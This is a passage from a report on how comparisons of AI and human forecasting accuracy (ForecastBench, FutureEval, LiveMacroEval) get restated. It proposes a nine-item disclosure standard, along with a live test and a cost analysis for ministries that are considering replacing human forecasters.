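Later writers may report a small gap as a win for one side, even when the evaluator described it carefully. In a July 2026 post with "parity" in its title, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that its ForecastBench results were "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". In November Vivalt wrote that AI "has been doing better than humans" on tasks such as forecasting geopolitical events, and cited only the institute's July post for this.

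### How others restated the parity claim

Vivalt's sentence presents a likely tie as an AI lead. It also refers to humans in general rather than superforecasters, and to geopolitical events rather than ForecastBench's questions. The claim has some support. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd place on ForecastBench by October 2025, behind many language models. The July post also reports that many AI systems likely outperform superforecasters on dataset questions, some of which concern the number of riots and other conflict events. But the post gives no separate result for geopolitical questions, and few officials would take "humans" to mean members of the public in a one-hour survey.

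Vivalt is more careful about the study's own results, which cover about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the experiments' plans. Vivalt explicitly limits the findings to outcomes that could be matched to a published result and standardised. The sentence about humans is background in the introduction, and none of the study's figures depend on it.

Other restatements change different parts of the claim. De Neufville explains parity as being "statistically indistinguishable" from skilled forecasters, which is a weaker claim. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, writes that ForecastBench "directly compares" AI forecasts with human baselines. That was true of the 2024 round, but current systems answer different questions than the superforecasters did.

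Some restatements make the AI result sound weaker than it is. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes the company's system as ahead of "the median superforecaster", and Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) attributes the human score to "the typical superforecaster". ForecastBench scores the panel's median forecast on each question, which is harder to beat. Harford's article is otherwise a good model for a general audience, because he explains that the two sides answered different questions and quotes the institute's warning that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

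Headlines can favour the human side too. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers a season in which chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.49). The title of Wilson's summer post also states that the Pros beat the bots, although the p-value was 0.935. Wilson explains in the post's first finding that the sample cannot confirm a real human lead, but someone who reads only the title would miss this.

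### A dispute over a survey summary

The institute also regularly collects forecasts about AI from AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In results from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. A summary on the institute's blog called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on progress in automated forecasting.

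In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects to the word "bullish" and quotes a passage from the full report that the blog summary left out. Many respondents thought AI did well on data-rich questions but struggled with geopolitical judgement. Others thought a fixed 2024 baseline, many data-heavy questions and repeated AI attempts made an early AI win more likely. One respondent pointed out that if enough systems try, one will eventually pass by chance.

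People may expect AI to pass a test soon because they think the test favours AI, so an early date does not show that they expect AI to become the better forecaster. The summary reported the dates correctly and mentioned that respondents debated what the milestone would mean, but "bullish" could describe either expectation. Good Judgment's selection of comments does not show how many superforecasters held each view. One quoted commenter argues that beating the superforecaster median would be very hard for AI.

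Good Judgment's article also makes a mistake of its own, giving the Brier scores on market questions as 0.40 for superforecasters and 0.59 for the best AI system. In April, Good Judgment gave them as 0.039 and 0.059, about a tenth as large. A score of 0.40 would be worse than always answering 50%.

According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier dispute about the same panel led the Forecasting Research Institute to revise both its report and the post after readers found an error in how it had presented a survey question. The question involved predicting other people's judgements, which is easy to confuse with predicting the event itself.

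### Existing proposals

Paleka and colleagues divide the problems with AI forecasting evaluations into two groups. Some, such as leakage, make the result unreliable. Others, such as an unrepresentative set of questions, make a reliable result a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Most proposals for better reporting deal with only some of these problems.

Dominus objects less to the institute's claim than to "how the number travels downstream", and proposes two changes to ForecastBench. The leaderboard would show the score a forecaster would get by repeating the supplied market price, and people would quote scores relative to the market instead of the Brier Index. Both changes would take little work because the benchmark's software already calculates what they need. The copied-price score would remain useful after a new superforecaster round, since it depends only on the questions. Neither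 change would account for differences in dates or panels.

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch invites AI companies to compete against Good Judgment's superforecasters with the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules. None had accepted when Hatch wrote. Using the same questions would remove the need to adjust for difficulty. However, Hatch does not say whether forecasters could revise their forecasts, and asks for "enough questions to matter" without giving a number. Neither Hatch nor Good Judgment's fuller July proposal specifies what gap in scores would be too small to matter.

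Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Their report for RAND, a US research organisation, covers forecasts about AI rather than by AI, but two of its recommendations apply here. Independent groups should test influential forecasting models, as happens with climate and economic models. Forecasters should also link their forecasts to decisions, because officials cannot tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would change that chance.

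EPIFORGE, a 2021 checklist for reporting forecasts from epidemic models, recommends that researchers state whether they made their forecasts in real time or afterwards, how far ahead they forecast and, where possible, how their model compared with a benchmark. To use it for comparing AI with people, evaluators would need to add items on the human panel and on revisions.

### A proposed standard

The standard below, proposed in this report, would require anyone who publishes a claim about AI and human forecasters to state nine things. No organisation has adopted it.

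1. The information dates of both sides, and whether the forecasts were live. A few days of news can be worth more than the gap between two good forecasters, and backtests can mislead. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected real-time forecasts of US inflation from ChatGPT and found them largely inaccurate and out of date, although simulated forecasts of past inflation had matched existing benchmarks. Bright Line Watch shows how to disclose dates. It gives the date of its Metaculus probabilities and adds that it checked the questions' status separately, eight days later.

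2. The revision policy, including how often each side actually revised. The same forecasts can win when only the last one counts and lose when the evaluator averages over time.

3. How and when the evaluator chose the questions and the scoring method, and which decisions the questions resemble. Choices made after seeing the results can create a winner. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. The AI's score included a statistical correction for poorly calibrated probabilities, which the researchers did not apply to the crowd. Without it, the AI scored 0.0999 and lost.

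4. The score of a simple baseline, and any human forecast that the AI could see. Readers otherwise cannot tell forecasting skill from copying. In LiveMacroEval, agents with web search could have looked up the economists' consensus, so Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it.

5. Results on at least two error scales, with a date for any index whose values change. Harford gives the superforecasters' overall ForecastBench score as 68.9. It was 70.9 in April, although their forecasts had not changed.

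6. Results with and without trimming, and the number of missing or rejected forecasts. The errors that an evaluator removes may be the ones that would do the most harm.

7. The human panel's date, size, selection and working method. "Superforecaster" does not always mean the same thing. Alexander applies it to Metaculus' Pros, but Hatch objects that Good Judgment considers people for the title only after they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site. Even Good Judgment could offer only its understanding that ForecastBench's researchers had assigned three superforecasters to each question before about eight took part.

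8. The equivalence margin, set before the results and justified by a use. Without one, an evaluator can reach "statistically indistinguishable" more easily by asking fewer questions.

9. The scope of the claim, meaning the AI system and version, the kinds of question, the horizons and the period. Small changes in definition can matter a great deal. In one survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour was 2116.

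This is a minimum for public claims, and it requires disclosure, not perfection. An evaluator who could not match the dates may still publish, as long as the claim makes the difference clear. For Cassi AI's results on market questions, a sufficient statement might read:

> On 11 August 2026, Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 on ForecastBench's market questions. The median forecast of a July 2024 superforecaster panel scored 75.6, and repeating the supplied market price would have scored 70.9. Cassi's Brier score relative to the market was −0.0220, and the panel's was −0.0173. About eight superforecasters answered each of the panel's questions. The two sides answered different yes-or-no questions, and each side had news up to its own deadline. Only the forecasts standing at the deadline counted, and we trimmed no results. Chance could explain the difference, and we set no equivalence margin.

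This takes about 100 words. A headline has no room for them, but a press release or the first paragraph of a summary does.

### Three claims compared with the standard

The table applies the nine items to three claims: likely parity on ForecastBench, a small human lead in FutureEval, and GPT-5's tie with economists in LiveMacroEval.

| Item | ForecastBench, July 2026 | FutureEval, spring and summer 2026 | LiveMacroEval, 2026 |
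|---|---|---|---|
| Information dates | Two years apart | Pros may answer up to three days before bots | Agents search until the last hour; economists' estimates may be days old |
| Revision policy | Forecast at the deadline counts | Forecast at the close counts | Agents update hourly; economists may revise |
| Questions | Chosen by rule, different for each side | Same for both sides, short horizons | Same 16 US statistics for both sides |
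| Baseline and visible forecasts | Both sides could see market prices; no score shown for copying them | Bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts; headline score has no baseline | Statistical baseline; agents could look up the consensus |
| Error scales | Brier Index | Head-to-head points | Share-price score, simulated bets, relative error |
| Trimming and gaps | No trimming; missing forecasts count as 50% | Software rejects some extreme numeric forecasts | No trimming in the main score |
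| Human panel | 39 superforecasters in 2024, about eight per question | Ten Pros, who can read one another's forecasts | Median of a current survey of economists |
| Equivalence margin | None | None | None |
| Scope | Limited to ForecastBench in the title | Ten best bots, but the titles refer to "bots" | Best of four agents |

FutureEval comes closest to a direct comparison, since AI and human forecasters answer the same new questions at nearly the same time. Its main omission is a margin that defines how close their results must be to count as parity. Metaculus could set one at no cost before the next season, so that readers know the standard in advance.

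Better wording can disclose that ForecastBench's human and AI forecasts differ in questions and dates, but removing that difference requires new human forecasts. The July post includes a warning about the 2024 baseline but doesn't give the panel's size or explain how the panel worked.

LiveMacroEval does best on error scales and baselines, which include estimates from five regional Federal Reserve banks, but its claim is broader than its result. Zhao and colleagues state in their introduction that the top agent, GPT-5, tied with the consensus. The other three agents scored below the consensus, but the abstract describes the agents' overall accuracy as "broadly comparable" to professional benchmarks. The same announcements determined both GPT-5's rank as top agent and its tie with the consensus, so luck may have raised its score.

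### A stricter test for replacing people

Before a ministry replaces its human forecasters with an AI system, it should require the system to pass a live test, in addition to disclosure. The test should use questions from the ministry's own work and give both sides the same deadlines and information. The human forecasters should work as they normally do, including any discussion and updates that are part of their service. The ministry should set how much worse than the human forecasters the AI may be, and the AI should pass only if the evidence rules out a larger gap.

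Someone with no stake in the result should run the test, because AI developers gain if the system passes and companies that sell human forecasts gain if it fails. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument for keeping forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

The test should also cover how the system behaves when it is wrong or unsure. The 80% ranges that Vivalt collected contained 75–83% of the results for five of the six models but only 65% for GPT-5.1, so a ministry relying on that model would have seen results outside the range much more often than it expected. Repeated requests should also give similar answers. When Vivalt sent the same requests twice, the two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.99 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.90 for GPT-5.1. A new model version would need at least a shorter repeat of the test, because the old version's average may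 not apply to it.

A panel provides discussion as well as accuracy. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, and cites research by Philip Tetlock and others which found that participating in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A ministry could keep some of this benefit by holding occasional planning exercises while software supplies the routine probabilities. It should decide whether it needs the discussion before switching to software, since accuracy scores will not measure what is lost.

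### Cost and delay

Human forecasts are the main expense. The guaranteed payments in ForecastBench's 2024 round were $39,000 for 200 questions, or $195 per question. By comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the top 15 bot makers in a Metaculus survey spent about $1.40 per question.

For a test of whether the AI is worse by more than a margin δ, the sample-size formula used earlier becomes

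n = (2.49σ/δ)².

The 2.49 combines a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing if the two sides are equally accurate. With σ at 0.15 and a margin of 0.02 on the Brier scale, the ministry needs about 350 questions, and the human forecasts would cost $68,000. A margin of 0.01 raises this to about 1,400 questions and $273,000.

A ministry that already employs a panel can test an AI system much more cheaply by running it in the background on the panel's questions. The AI's forecasts on 350 questions would cost about $500. But a panel that answers 20 questions a month would take about a year and a half to answer that many, and the developer will probably have released a better model by then.

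The delay is a serious objection to strict standards. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. Vivalt similarly argues that randomised trials may remain the best evidence on policies, but decision-makers often have none, and an AI forecast then only has to improve on human forecasts.

That is a sensible threshold, but Vivalt's study cannot show whether AI meets it, because the study has no human panel. The argument depends on the kind of comparison that the introduction overstates. It is stronger when nobody would otherwise make a forecast, because the relevant alternative is then a simple baseline, such as the average effect of earlier programmes, and the AI can be useful without matching any human.

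Before the stricter test is complete, a ministry can also give an AI system's forecasts to the panel or to officials as a second opinion. If the developer has met the minimum for disclosure, officials can judge how much weight to give them. The ministry would save less money, but it could still correct the AI's mistakes and would collect the evidence for the stricter test.

Whether to replace the panel before that test is complete depends on how much harm a bad forecast would cause. At the prices above, switching saves about $194 per question. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is materially worse than the panel. Ignoring any benefit if the AI is better, an early switch is worthwhile only if a materially worse forecaster would cause less than about $970 of harm per question on average. The harm may be below that figure for routine briefings, but it would not be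 for forecasts that determine how much vaccine to order.
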